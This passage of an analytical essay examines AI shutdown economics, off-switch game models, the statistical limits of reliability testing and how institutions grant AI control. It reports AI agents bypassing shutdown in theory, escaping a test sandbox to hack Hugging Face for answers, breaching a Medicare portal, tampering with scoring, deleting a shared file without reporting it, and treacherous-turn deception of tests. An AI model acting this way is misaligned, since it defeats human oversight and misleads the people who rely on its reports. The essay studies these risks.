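| Much office work | $500 billion | 5% |
| Hospitals, payments and deliveries too | $3 trillion | 30% |
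| Nearly everything | $8 trillion | 80% |

The last row assumes a loss of nearly a month of world output. Evidence that would easily justify a shutdown in the first row would be far too weak to justify one in the last.

More capable AI could also do more harm, and if H grew as fast as C, the threshold would stay the same. If the harm is human extinction, valuing 8 billion lives at $1 million each makes H $8,000 trillion, so even the most expensive shutdown in the table would be worth its cost if p were above 0.1 percent. But someone who puts the probability at one in a million would still refuse to shut the AI down, and people's estimates of the probability of extinction differ by far more than the gap between those two figures.

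Companies and governments can also have different thresholds for shutting AI down. Suppose that shutting down one company's models for a month would cost the company $2 billion and its customers another $2 billion, and might prevent $100 billion of harm. For society as a whole, the shutdown is worthwhile if the chance of preventing that harm is above 4 percent. If the company would have to pay for only $4 billion of the harm, its own threshold is 50 percent. When the chance is between 4 and 50 percent, a shutdown would benefit society but lose the company money on average.

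MIRI gives an example of how reluctant people can be to turn something off. When Thomas Edison died in 1931, the US government briefly considered cutting off electricity nationwide for two minutes as a tribute. Critics said this would cost tens of millions of dollars and put lives at risk, and President Hoover led a voluntary one-minute dimming of lights instead. The blackout would not have prevented any harm, so the critics' position fits the formula, and the example is a poor guide to what people would do in an emergency. But it does show how quickly a society can come to depend on a technology, since Edison had opened his first power station in New York only 49 years earlier.

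MIRI argues that people would accept a damaging shutdown only if they agreed that the threat was real, and that opponents would organize against any plan likely to kill people and cost billions of dollars. It cites the North American blackout of 2003, which caused as many as 90 deaths, and the Texas power failures of 2021, which it says killed some 700 people. The official Texas count was 246, and the figure of 700 is an estimate. These deaths are a fair guide to the harm from turning off AI only if AI comes to run the power grid or people have to cut power to large areas to stop it.

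### How much people already rely on AI

A long shutdown would cost AI companies a lot of money. Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) reports that Anthropic took in $17 billion in those three months. A month without its models would cost the company almost $6 billion in revenue, not counting any losses to its customers. Anthropic has also disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. It would struggle to meet them without income from its models, so its suppliers and lenders would also have reason to oppose a shutdown.

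Short interruptions to AI services have so far been more of a nuisance than an emergency for users. When ChatGPT failed for many users for much of the day on 10 June 2025, they could turn to its competitors. They couldn't do that if every AI service were shut down.

Some users object strongly to losing even one AI model, and their protests can delay its withdrawal. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, then restored it for paying customers within days because so many people complained. Users protested again when OpenAI retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026, but the company went ahead. It said that by then only about 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day.

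In October 2026, some organizations cut off access to their own services as a precaution. Security researchers using AI had found two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70 percent of websites. News of the flaws leaked early, and many people feared that attackers would use AI to exploit them before website owners installed the fixes. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026). Five days after the fixes came out, SC Media UK reported successful attacks on a researcher's decoy servers but no mass attacks.

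These organizations acted without waiting for a disaster, which suggests that people will sometimes give up a useful service in time. But the conditions were favorable. The interruption was short, each organization was protecting its own site, and engineers could check that the flaws were real. A warning that a popular AI system had hidden aims would be much harder to check, and the people who had to turn it off might not be the ones in most danger.

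To switch an AI system off, people also have to know that something has gone wrong. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not find out until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". The threshold for a shutdown made no difference during those months, because the government did not know about the breach. An agent trying to do serious damage could have used that time to spread.

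### The off-switch game

An AI system might also try to stop people from turning it off, since it can achieve little once it is off. Models have resisted shutdown in some tests, but Thorstad (2026) argues in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that these results are weak evidence about what an AI would do in a catastrophe.

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, used a simple mathematical model to ask when an AI would have a reason to leave its off switch alone. A robot is considering an action that is worth U to a person. U may be positive or negative, and only the person knows which. The robot wants whatever is best for the person. It has three choices:

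- **Act at once**, bypassing the off switch. On average, this is worth E[U], the expected value of U.
- **Turn itself off.** This is worth 0.
- **Propose the action and wait.** A rational person allows it if U is positive and turns the robot off if U is negative. The result is U or 0, whichever is larger, so on average this is worth E[max(U, 0)].

The larger of U and 0 is never less than either one. Waiting is therefore at least as good as the other choices, and it is better if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative.

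Suppose the robot thinks there is a 60 percent chance that U is +10 and a 40 percent chance that it is −10.

Acting at once: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2

Waiting: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

The robot gains 4 by waiting because the person will stop it in the 40 percent of cases where the action would do harm. When the person presses the switch, the robot gets useful information, namely that the action was bad.

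### When people make mistakes

Now suppose that the person makes the wrong choice with probability e. They sometimes block a good action and sometimes allow a bad one, so waiting is worth

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 + 0.4 × e × (−10) = 6 − 10e

Acting at once is still worth 2. The advantage of waiting disappears when e reaches 0.4, and above that the robot does better by bypassing the switch. The more confident the robot is, the fewer human mistakes it takes to reach this point.

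| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of waiting if the person never errs | Error rate at which waiting has no advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| 80% | 6 | 8 | 20% |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 5% |
| 99.9% | 9.98 | 9.99 | 0.1% |

In this example, the robot waits only if it expects the person to make fewer mistakes than it would by acting alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. Because the car has a good idea of what to do and the toddler does not, it would be irresponsible to show the toddler an off switch. A superintelligent AI might see adults much as the car sees the toddler.

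Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, found the exact threshold for a version in which the robot's beliefs about U follow a bell curve. Let μ be the average value it expects, σ the standard deviation (a measure of its uncertainty), and β a measure of how erratic the person is. The robot is willing to wait only if

|μ| ≤ σ²/(2β)

With μ = 2, σ = 10 and β = 5, the right-hand side is 10, so the robot waits. If it learns more about the person and σ falls to 4, the right-hand side drops to 1.6, and the robot acts without asking. A robot that accepts correction at first can therefore stop accepting it as it learns more about the person.

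Designers could keep the robot more uncertain than the evidence justifies, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that this makes it less useful because it becomes worse at telling good actions from bad ones. The loss grows when it has more actions to choose from. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites a related result by Milli and others. When people are not perfectly rational, an AI that works out what they really want can serve them better than one that follows their orders literally.

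### What the game leaves out

The game's most important assumption is that the robot wants what is best for the person. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out that building such an AI is a difficult open problem. A misaligned AI has a different goal, so learning that people dislike its plan gives it no reason to stop. The game therefore shows how a well-designed AI could be safe to correct, but it offers little protection against the AI systems people would most need to turn off.

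An error in the AI's idea of what people value can have the same effect. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example in which a programmer's sign error makes the AI count a loss of 50 as a large gain. The AI is sure that its action is good, so it ignores an order to shut down. This happens in 5 percent of cases, and the average loss across all cases is 2.5, which is more than the AI could ever gain. Carey finds that forcing the AI to obey the order, whatever it believes, once again makes the game worth playing. This protection fails if the AI can avoid situations where people can give the order.

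An AI may also know things that people do not. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, imagine an assistant that has code for deleting files. The person knows whether their computer runs the old or the new operating system, and the assistant knows which of the two the code is for. All four combinations are equally likely:

| | Code for old system | Code for new system |
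|---|---|---|
| Old system | +3 | −5 |
| New system | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person learns nothing about the code. They therefore refuse on the old system, where running it would be worth −1 on average, and agree on the new one, where it would be worth +2. The average result is 1. If the assistant runs the old code without asking and asks only about the new code, the average rises to 1.75. The best assistant therefore sometimes acts without asking, even when the person is perfectly rational and shares its interests. Garber and colleagues also found cases in which giving the person more information makes the assistant ask less often. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) responds to this version of the game by proposing a set of goals that would guarantee that the assistant accepts shutdown, so the problem may be solvable if developers can build those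 goals in.

The original game also lasts for only one decision. In a longer game, an AI that is told to shut down after proposing a bad action may prefer to stay on and propose a better one. *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* shows that giving people a "wait" option as well as an off switch can fix this. Asking for permission also takes people's time, so a helpful AI will sometimes act without asking. According to the essay, these failures are fairly mild, because the AI usually pauses or acts cautiously and is unlikely to take the action people have just rejected.

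Agrawal and colleagues show that AI agents that would each wait for permission when acting alone may stop waiting when others are also acting, because one agent's action can change the value of another's. The problem does not arise if the effects of their actions add up, but it appears in several cases where they do not.

Thorstad thinks researchers have made shutdown look harder than it is. A theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley shows that, under certain assumptions, an agent that expects to do better by staying on will try to prevent people from pressing its off switch. Thorstad objects that the theorem leaves out how a request to stop affects the agent. An urgent request is evidence that something terrible may happen, and an agent that cares about people's wishes will also dislike disobeying them. His dog, for example, would rather eat what it finds on a walk, but drops it when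 told to. He argues that an agent can fall well short of perfect obedience and still care enough about people to heed an emphatic warning rather than cause a catastrophe.

This is a good reply to the claim that almost any goal would make an AI resist shutdown. But it works only if the AI cares about people to some degree, and Thorstad does not show that developers can rely on that.

Thorstad also warns that making AI indifferent to shutdown can make it less useful. In one experiment, researchers trained coin-collecting agents on a grid to have no preference between a short game and a long one. The agents did not resist an early end, but they also passed up coins they could have collected by making the game last longer. A company that trained its AI this way might lose customers to a competitor that did not.

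## What testing and simulation can prove

People would seldom need an off switch if they gave critical tasks only to machines that had proved reliable. Under the caution premise, people will be this selective, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect machines to gain that trust through less critical work. How much this caution protects people depends on what counts as proof of reliability. A system can pass an exam, or run for a year without an accident, and still fail far too often for a job in which one failure kills hundreds of people.

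### The rule of three

Suppose a machine does a task n times without failing. It may be perfect, or it may have been lucky. If it fails with probability p each time, and each trial is independent of the others, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)^n. Statisticians usually look for the value of p at which such a clean record would have only a 5 percent chance of happening:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

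Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, if a machine completes n trials without a failure, we can be 95 percent confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. After 300 such trials, that bound is 1 percent. For 99 percent confidence, the bound is about 4.6/n. If the machine fails once during the trials, the 95 percent bound rises to about 4.7/n.

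Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, get a similar answer by asking what an observer should believe. If the observer starts with no opinion about a program and it runs for t0 hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another t hours is

t0/(t0 + t)

A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of lasting another 1,000 and a 10 percent chance of lasting another 9,000. Greater confidence has to come from what the observer knew before the test. To conclude from a 1,000-hour test that the program will probably last a million hours, the observer must more or less have believed it at the start.

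### Billions of hours and millions of miles

A common requirement for critical systems in civil aircraft is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini point out that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems. By the rule of three, showing that a system meets the requirement takes about three billion hours without a failure.

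| Copies running day and night | Time needed for three billion hours |
|---|---|
| 1 | 342,000 years |
| 100 | 3,420 years |
| 10,000 | 34 years |
| 1 million | 4 months |

A large AI company could run a million copies of a program to test it, which nobody could do with aircraft. It would still need a realistic environment to run them in.

Driving requires less reliability per hour. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculates how far driverless cars would have to drive to prove that they are as safe as human drivers. In 2013, Americans had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives the distance the cars would have to drive without a death, which is 275 million miles. Americans together drive that far in less than an hour, but 100 test cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years.

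This is the best case, in which the cars never kill anyone. The table shows the miles needed for this and for two harder goals.

| What the test has to show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than for human drivers, with no failures in the test | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The cars' own rate to within 20%, if it equals the human rate | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
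| Rate 20% lower than for human drivers | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The test distance required grows quickly as the difference in safety between self-driving cars and human drivers shrinks. Showing that the cars cause 5 percent fewer deaths would take 215 billion miles, or nearly 10,000 years for the 100 test cars. The death rate with human drivers also changes during the test. In 1994, the US rate was 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles.

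Crashes are common enough that two or three years of driving by the 100 test cars would show how often they happen. A car that seldom crashes will probably seldom kill, because most fatal crashes are more severe versions of ordinary ones. In the same way, a good record in minor matters can justify trust in major ones, but only if the worst outcomes have the same causes as the minor failures. A fleet with an excellent crash record could still be vulnerable to a hacker who takes over every car at once.

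Kalra and Paddock conclude that developers of self-driving cars "cannot drive their way to safety" and need other methods as well. They doubt that even those methods would show whether the cars are safe before they go on sale, so they recommend pilot programs and rules that change as evidence comes in. A commercial fleet can drive the necessary miles, but only after the public has started riding in it.

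### Finding and fixing the faults

Testers fix the causes of the failures they find, so a program should become more reliable during testing. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA engineers Butler and Finelli examined whether this could make extreme reliability provable. They used data from six programs to project how the failure rate would fall as programmers removed one bug after another. To reach a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight, testers would have to wait between 45,000 and 680,000 years before the last bug they needed to fix appeared.

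Testing finds the most frequent faults first, so each remaining fault is rarer and takes longer to find, and removing it improves reliability less. In Littlewood and Strigini's figures for a military-style command and control system, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. In some other large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

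A repair can also introduce a new fault of any severity. The only way to rule this out by testing is to run the repaired program for a long time.

Butler and Finelli found one exception, for programs that rarely receive inputs. If each test took a tenth of a second, a program that receives one input a month would need only 16 days of testing, while one that receives ten inputs a second would need over a million years. Flight controls receive inputs too often to benefit from this exception. An AI system that makes a few large decisions a year could benefit, provided that testers could supply realistic cases and tell good decisions from bad ones.

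The software in use may still be good. Butler and Finelli predicted that major disasters would become more frequent unless methods changed, yet airline travel has become much safer since 1993. Their result limits what people can know in advance about how reliable software is. They also observed that industry had already put computers into life-critical roles "where previously caution had precluded their use", without statistical proof that the computers were reliable enough. If "proved reliable" means proved by counting failures, engineers have not followed the caution premise even in aviation, where they have relied on other kinds of evidence.

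### What simulation adds

Simulation can supply many of the missing hours of testing. A simulated crash hurts nobody, a simulation can run faster than real time, and testers can repeat a dangerous situation as often as they like.

The last advantage saves the most work. Suppose a certain emergency, such as a child running out from behind a truck, happens once every million miles. If a car handles 3,000 simulated versions without a failure, the rule of three puts its failure rate below 1 in 1,000 emergencies, or one failure per billion miles from this cause. On the road, the car would have to drive three billion miles to meet the emergency 3,000 times.

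In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini revisited their earlier paper in *"Validation of ultra-high dependability…" – 20 years on* and agreed that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests possible. But as the number of tests stops being the problem, it matters more whether the simulation works correctly and whether the part that judges the test results is right.

Even exam questions are hard to mark correctly. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) closely checked 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult test for AI models, and found that 16 of the official answers were incorrect or physically impossible. Exam questions at least have definite answers, whereas a simulator for an AI manager or military planner would need some way to decide whether a plan was good. If it consistently approved one kind of bad plan, running more tests would never expose the mistake.

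### Where simulation falls short

A simulator contains only the situations its makers thought of, or that its methods can generate from data they collected. Suppose self-driving cars meet some situation missing from the simulator once every 10 million miles, and half of these encounters are fatal. The cars would then kill people at more than four times the rate human drivers do, and a trillion simulated miles would not reveal this.

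AI developers have missed situations that look obvious afterward. Narayanan and Kapoor mention Sydney, an early Microsoft chatbot that began behaving wildly in long conversations because its developers apparently had not expected people to chat for more than a few turns. They also cite the Gemini image generator, which Google seems never to have tested on historical figures. Neither mistake did much damage, and users found both quickly. A similar gap in the testing of a power-grid controller might stay hidden until an unusual storm.

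Testing is also safe only if the system stays inside the test environment. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI agents broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. They were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

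Even a good test goes out of date when the system changes. Traditional engineers limit this problem by changing one part of a trusted design at a time and testing that part thoroughly. A new AI model usually differs from its predecessor throughout, because training changes many or all of its parameters at once. The predecessor's test record is then evidence about the company's methods more than about the new model.

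AI models are replaced so often that few have long records. When Google researchers tested 18 leading models for a paper in November 2026, 16 had been on the market for less than four months. The researchers had also planned to test Gemini 3.5 Flash, but Google had retired it and redirected requests to Gemini 3.6 Flash. A customer who had spent the summer checking the old model would then have been using a different one.

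### The sepsis tool

A test can go wrong without anyone cheating. Epic, an American hospital software company, made a tool to predict which patients will develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed highly accurate when the company tested it, but Narayanan and Kapoor recount that in hospitals it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts.

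Researchers at the University of Michigan published an independent check in 2021, using about 38,000 hospital stays. Around 7 percent of the patients developed sepsis, and the tool raised an alert for 18 percent. For every 1,000 patients, this means roughly the following:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 23 | 157 |
| No alert | 47 | 773 |

Part of the explanation is that one of the tool's inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. Doctors prescribe antibiotics when they suspect sepsis, so the prescription was an excellent clue to the diagnosis in the old records the tool learned from. On a ward, the tool lacks this clue until the doctor already suspects sepsis and no longer needs the tool.

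More testing of the same kind would not have helped, because even a million old records would have contained the same clue and produced the same inflated score, only with a smaller margin of error. The rule of three assumes that the trials resemble later use, and no one can tell from the trial results whether they do.

Narayanan and Kapoor use the case to explain why critical fields adopt complex models slowly. The case is fair evidence that such models are hard to check and that outsiders can find their faults. But many hospitals were already using the tool when the Michigan researchers measured its performance. Those hospitals were still cautious, but they had accepted a test that looked sound.

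### Redundancy, proof and narrow limits

Engineers have several ways to justify trust in a system without running it for billions of hours. One is redundancy, such as having three programs do the same job and vote on the answer. If each program fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, two will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs.

Assuming that failures are independent is reasonable for hardware, where parts wear out at different times, but much less so for software. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, which Butler and Finelli describe, programmers wrote 27 versions of one program and ran them on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so even programmers working separately tend to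 make mistakes on the same ones. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini report in *Modelling software design diversity* that having several versions brings some improvement. But developers can't assume they will get the full benefit of independent failures, and measuring how often the versions fail together takes as long as testing a single very reliable program.

Mathematical proof avoids the counting problem because it can show that a program meets its specification for every possible input. In *Design for Validation*, Johnson and Butler argue that life-critical computers need this kind of rigor, but that it is practical only if engineers design the system for it from the start. Littlewood and Strigini add that a proof may contain errors, and that it applies to a formal description of the system and its surroundings, which may be inaccurate.

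AI can now produce computer-checked proofs of very hard theorems, so proving things about ordinary software should become easier. Proving that an AI model is safe is a different problem, because no one wrote the model's rules line by line and no one can write an exact specification of "does what its users would want". Proof is more promising for the simpler software around a model, such as a program that blocks certain commands.

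Such a blocking program is one example of the third approach, which is to limit what a system can do and where. If a system makes a dangerous error once in a million hours, and a separate guard stops 999 out of 1,000 such errors, a catastrophe happens once in a billion hours. To show this, testers would need about three million hours without a dangerous error by the system and 3,000 trials without a failure by the guard, instead of three billion hours without a catastrophe when testing both together. A hundred copies of the system could complete the three million hours in under four years.

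The guard must not fail for the same reasons as the system it limits. A mechanical speed limiter on a shuttle bus plausibly meets this condition. A second AI model trained on the same data is less likely to meet it, as is any guard on a system clever enough to look for ways around it. Narrow limits also reduce what the system can be used for, and people buy general AI agents because they can do many different tasks.

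### How reliable AI models are now

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested AI models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four that differ only in details. The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues calculated that these models would get all four questions in a group right four times each, or 16 correct answers in a row, 86 percent of the time on average.

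Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* tests reliability by measuring how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It uses 25 scenarios and repeats each variant five times, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). Cheating includes tampering with the scoring and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. One agent, asked to free up space in shared storage, deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and did not report the deletion.

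| Model | Exam, one try | Exam, all 16 tries | Cheating rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% | 8.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 92.5% | 68.9% | 18.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% | 4.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 87.1% | 56.8% | 62.8% |

Another model on sale, Grok 4.7, cheated in 50.9 percent of runs. Gemini 4 Neon is more consistent than Claude Fable 5.2 on the exam but cheats about twice as often, so an agent's record for accuracy is a poor guide to whether it will stay within limits.

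The exam scores understate how well the models do in everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one AI model had failed. Individual human testers got 91 percent right on the original question in each group, which is below the best models' score on a single try. A critical task may still require more reliability than the average person has, especially if one model makes the decisions that thousands of people used to make separately.

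The pattern of errors matters as much as the number. If GPT-6.2 Astra's mistakes were random, it would answer a question correctly 16 times in a row only about 70 percent of the time. The actual figure is 92 percent because it fails nearly the same questions every time. Testers can find and study errors that repeat. Across all the models, though, about half of the lost consistency comes from questions that a model gets right only some of the time.

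Passing one question is also limited evidence that a model will pass similar ones. When one of the top 12 models failed in a group of four questions, it usually failed only one and answered the other three correctly every time. Different models often failed the same question. In one group, 15 of the 18 models got the same question wrong but had little trouble with the rest. Asking several models to check one another would not have caught that error, as Knight and Leveson's experiment would lead us to expect.

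Gray Swan's lowest cheating rate, 0.8 percent, is good by current standards but far too high for a critical task. An agent that did 1,000 such tasks a day would cheat about eight times. To show that an agent cheats less than once in a million tasks, testers would need three million runs without any cheating. The scenarios presumably give agents an opportunity to cheat that many real tasks do not, so the rate in daily work may be lower.

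A bad result in minor work is more informative than a good one. The headline of Cawley (2026), *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, links minor cheating to higher-stakes settings, and some evidence supports the link. InternetUA describes August 2026 research by Anthropic in which models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved in more serious ways. An employer who catches an agent cheating on small jobs therefore has good reason to keep it away from large ones. Concluding that an agent is safe with large jobs because it never cheats on small ones needs further support.

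### A test that stopped a release

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorized to do, according to Reuters (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026).

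This supports the caution premise. A company facing fierce commercial competition gave up a flagship product because of a test, before any public disaster forced it to. Its caution applied to a general product, not just to use in critical tasks.

The case is limited as evidence because OpenAI chose the tests and the pass mark, and another company might have sold the same model. The tests also caught a model whose faults were visible, and they are less informative about a model whose faults are hidden.

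OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, less than two months after it shelved the earlier model. A developer who keeps changing a model until it passes a test may have removed the cause of the bad behavior, or may only have taught the model to behave well in situations that resemble the test, and passing that test doesn't show which. Gray Swan's results are better evidence because an outside company wrote the questions and keeps them private so that developers cannot train on them. GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest cheating rate of the 20 models Gray Swan measured.

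### Good behavior before trust

Every calculation so far assumes that a system behaves the same way in tests as in real use. Aircraft software does, because it cannot choose to work properly only until the airline trusts it. In the "treacherous turn" that Bostrom described, a misaligned AI behaves well until people trust it, then stops. Recent models show more signs than earlier ones of recognizing when someone is testing them.

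A calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose we think there is a 10 percent chance that a new system is misaligned. A well-aligned system passes every test. A misaligned one fails 1 percent of the tests that it mistakes for real use and passes all the tests it recognizes. The table shows how likely the system is to be misaligned after it has passed every test.

| Tests that a misaligned system would recognize | After 300 clean tests | After 3,000 clean tests |
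|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5% | Almost 0 |
| 90% | 7.6% | 0.5% |
| All | 10% | 10% |

If the system recognizes most tests, testers can compensate by running ten times as many, but if it recognizes all of them, they learn nothing from its good behavior, however long it continues. The numbers are invented, but this difference does not depend on them.

One response is to make tests indistinguishable from real work. This is feasible for small jobs, because testers can copy real requests and a cautious system would have to behave well on all of them. But it becomes harder as the stakes rise. Nobody can convincingly fake an AI system's control of a national power grid for a year, and a system could wait for an opportunity too large to stage.

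Narayanan and Kapoor reply that deception is an engineering problem and that defenders can look inside the system. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks behavior is the only evidence. In the example above, an inspection that caught 90 percent of misaligned systems would cut the probability from 10 percent to about 1 percent, even if the system recognized every test.

The inspection would also need a track record. Researchers would have to test it on deceptive systems to learn whether it catches 90 percent of them or 20 percent. They can train some deceptive systems deliberately, but a model that became deceptive by accident might look different inside, just as the sepsis patients on the ward differed from those in the records. Calling the problem one of engineering gives reason to hope for a solution, but it does not show that one exists or that people will wait for it.

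Waiting helps the defenders if they use the time to improve their inspections, but a patient misaligned system benefits if people instead spend that time watching it do good work and giving it more to do.

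## Where institutions have withheld control and where they have granted it

Aviation authorities, hospitals, stock exchanges and armies have spent decades deciding how much to leave to computers. Their decisions show how reluctant institutions are in practice to give machines control.

### How fast AI spreads in critical work

Narayanan and Kapoor's Knight First Amendment Institute essay draws on their earlier study of about 50 uses of "predictive optimization", software that predicts how individual people will behave so that an institution can decide how to treat them. One example is estimating whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most of these tools used regression, a statistical method older than computers, and a few hand-picked facts about each person. More complex machine learning was rare, and none of the tools used transformers, the type of model behind today's chatbots.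 Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that use lags decades behind invention in such fields. They think safety is a major reason and that regulators often enforce the delay.

The list is good evidence about institutions that buy software to judge people, but weaker evidence about AI in general, because a list of prediction tools is unlikely to include cases such as a doctor asking a chatbot about a patient.

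Kokotajlo, Alexander and their colleagues make this objection in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, arguing that the most aggressive adopters, not the most careful, set the pace of adoption. A hospital that wants a sepsis tool has to hold meetings, sign a contract and train its staff, but a doctor can open ChatGPT without asking anyone. They cite surveys in which 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, 79 percent of legal professionals used AI (up from 19 percent a year earlier), and 51 percent of government employees used it at least several times a week.

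The figure for doctors is misleading because it comes from a survey of only 107 physicians, according to epocrates' *The expanding role of AI chatbots in clinical decision-making* (2024). The American Hospital Association's *Are AI Chatbots Ready to Aid in Clinical Decision-Making?* (2024) adds that only doctors who already used general-purpose chatbots could take part, and that 97 percent of them did at least some checking of the output. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) is a better source. In early 2026, 72 percent of its respondents used AI for at least one task in their practice, up from 48 percent in 2024. The most common task was summarizing research and standards of care, at 39 percent, and only 17 percent used AI to help with diagnosis. Verasight's *Physicians Survey* found much less use, with 54 percent of 840 doctors using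 no AI in their practice.

For lawyers, the 79 percent figure was probably too high at the time, but their use of AI has since reached that level. The legal software company 8am (2026) found that use of general AI tools rose from 31 to 69 percent in a year. In June 2026, Bloomberg Law's *83% of Lawyers Use AI But Efficiency Gains Lag* (2026) reported an even higher share of lawyers using AI at work. The 8am survey also supports the claim that staff adopt AI informally. Only 46 percent of law firms had adopted general AI tools, 43 percent had no AI policy and no plans for one, and 9 percent actively enforced a policy.

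The figure for officials looks too high even now. Makridis, in *AI Adoption Rapidly Growing in Public Sector*, reports Gallup data from late 2025 showing that 21 percent of American public-sector employees used AI at least several times a week and another 22 percent used it occasionally. ITIF's *Over 70% of public servants worldwide use AI* (2026) gives a higher total from a Google-sponsored survey in ten countries.

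The AI Futures Project therefore overstated how much professionals used AI but was right that use would grow quickly and often without permission. But professionals mostly use AI for advice. A lawyer who asks a chatbot for a draft still decides what to file, and Gallup found only limited evidence in early 2026 that AI had fundamentally changed how organizations work. Narayanan and Kapoor have the better evidence on whether institutions formally let AI make decisions.

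Advice can still shape important decisions. When the US government announced new tariffs in April 2025, critics noticed that the rates matched a formula that four popular AI models recommended. The government denied using AI but did not say who had calculated the rates. Narayanan and Kapoor had argued that Americans used AI for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of their work hours in 2024, because most users turned to it infrequently. The AI Futures Project replies that hours are a poor measure, since an official could get a whole tariff policy from one session.

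Slow adoption also does not stop people who want to cause harm. In a later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan point out that an attacker does not have to go through "the slow process of organizational adoption". Neither does an AI agent that breaks into a system nobody gave it access to, as OpenAI's agent did with the Australian Medicare portal.

### Seven sectors compared

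| Sector | Main rule | Proof required | What AI did by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airliners | Regulators certify each design; US airlines must have two pilots | Extremely low failure rate, shown mainly by engineering analysis | Conventional autopilots fly and land; trained AI models do not |
| Driverless cars in California | Separate permits for each stage | 50,000 test miles per stage | Carried passengers on city streets, but not freeways |
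| Medicine in the US | The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorizes devices | Usually similarity to an approved device, sometimes a trial | Read scans, advised doctors and made a few narrow decisions alone |
| Power grids | Certified people run control rooms | Mostly the operator's own tests | Forecast demand and gave advice |
| Stock trading | Brokers check orders; exchanges halt trading after sharp moves | Mostly the firm's own tests | Traded without human approval |
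| US weapons | Commanders must be able to exercise human judgment over force | Realistic tests and a senior review | Found targets and steered some weapons, but had no power to launch nuclear weapons |
| AI companies' research | Few outside rules | Whatever the company chooses | Wrote most of the code and ran experiments |

### Aviation

Airlines have used automatic landing in passenger service since 1965, but the software follows fixed rules that engineers can trace. Narayanan and Kapoor note that regulators have held AI to existing safety standards instead of lowering them to encourage its use. In a 2024 roadmap, the US Federal Aviation Administration proposed starting with lower-risk uses of AI. It also distinguished models that stop learning before they enter service from models that keep learning afterward, which are much harder to certify.

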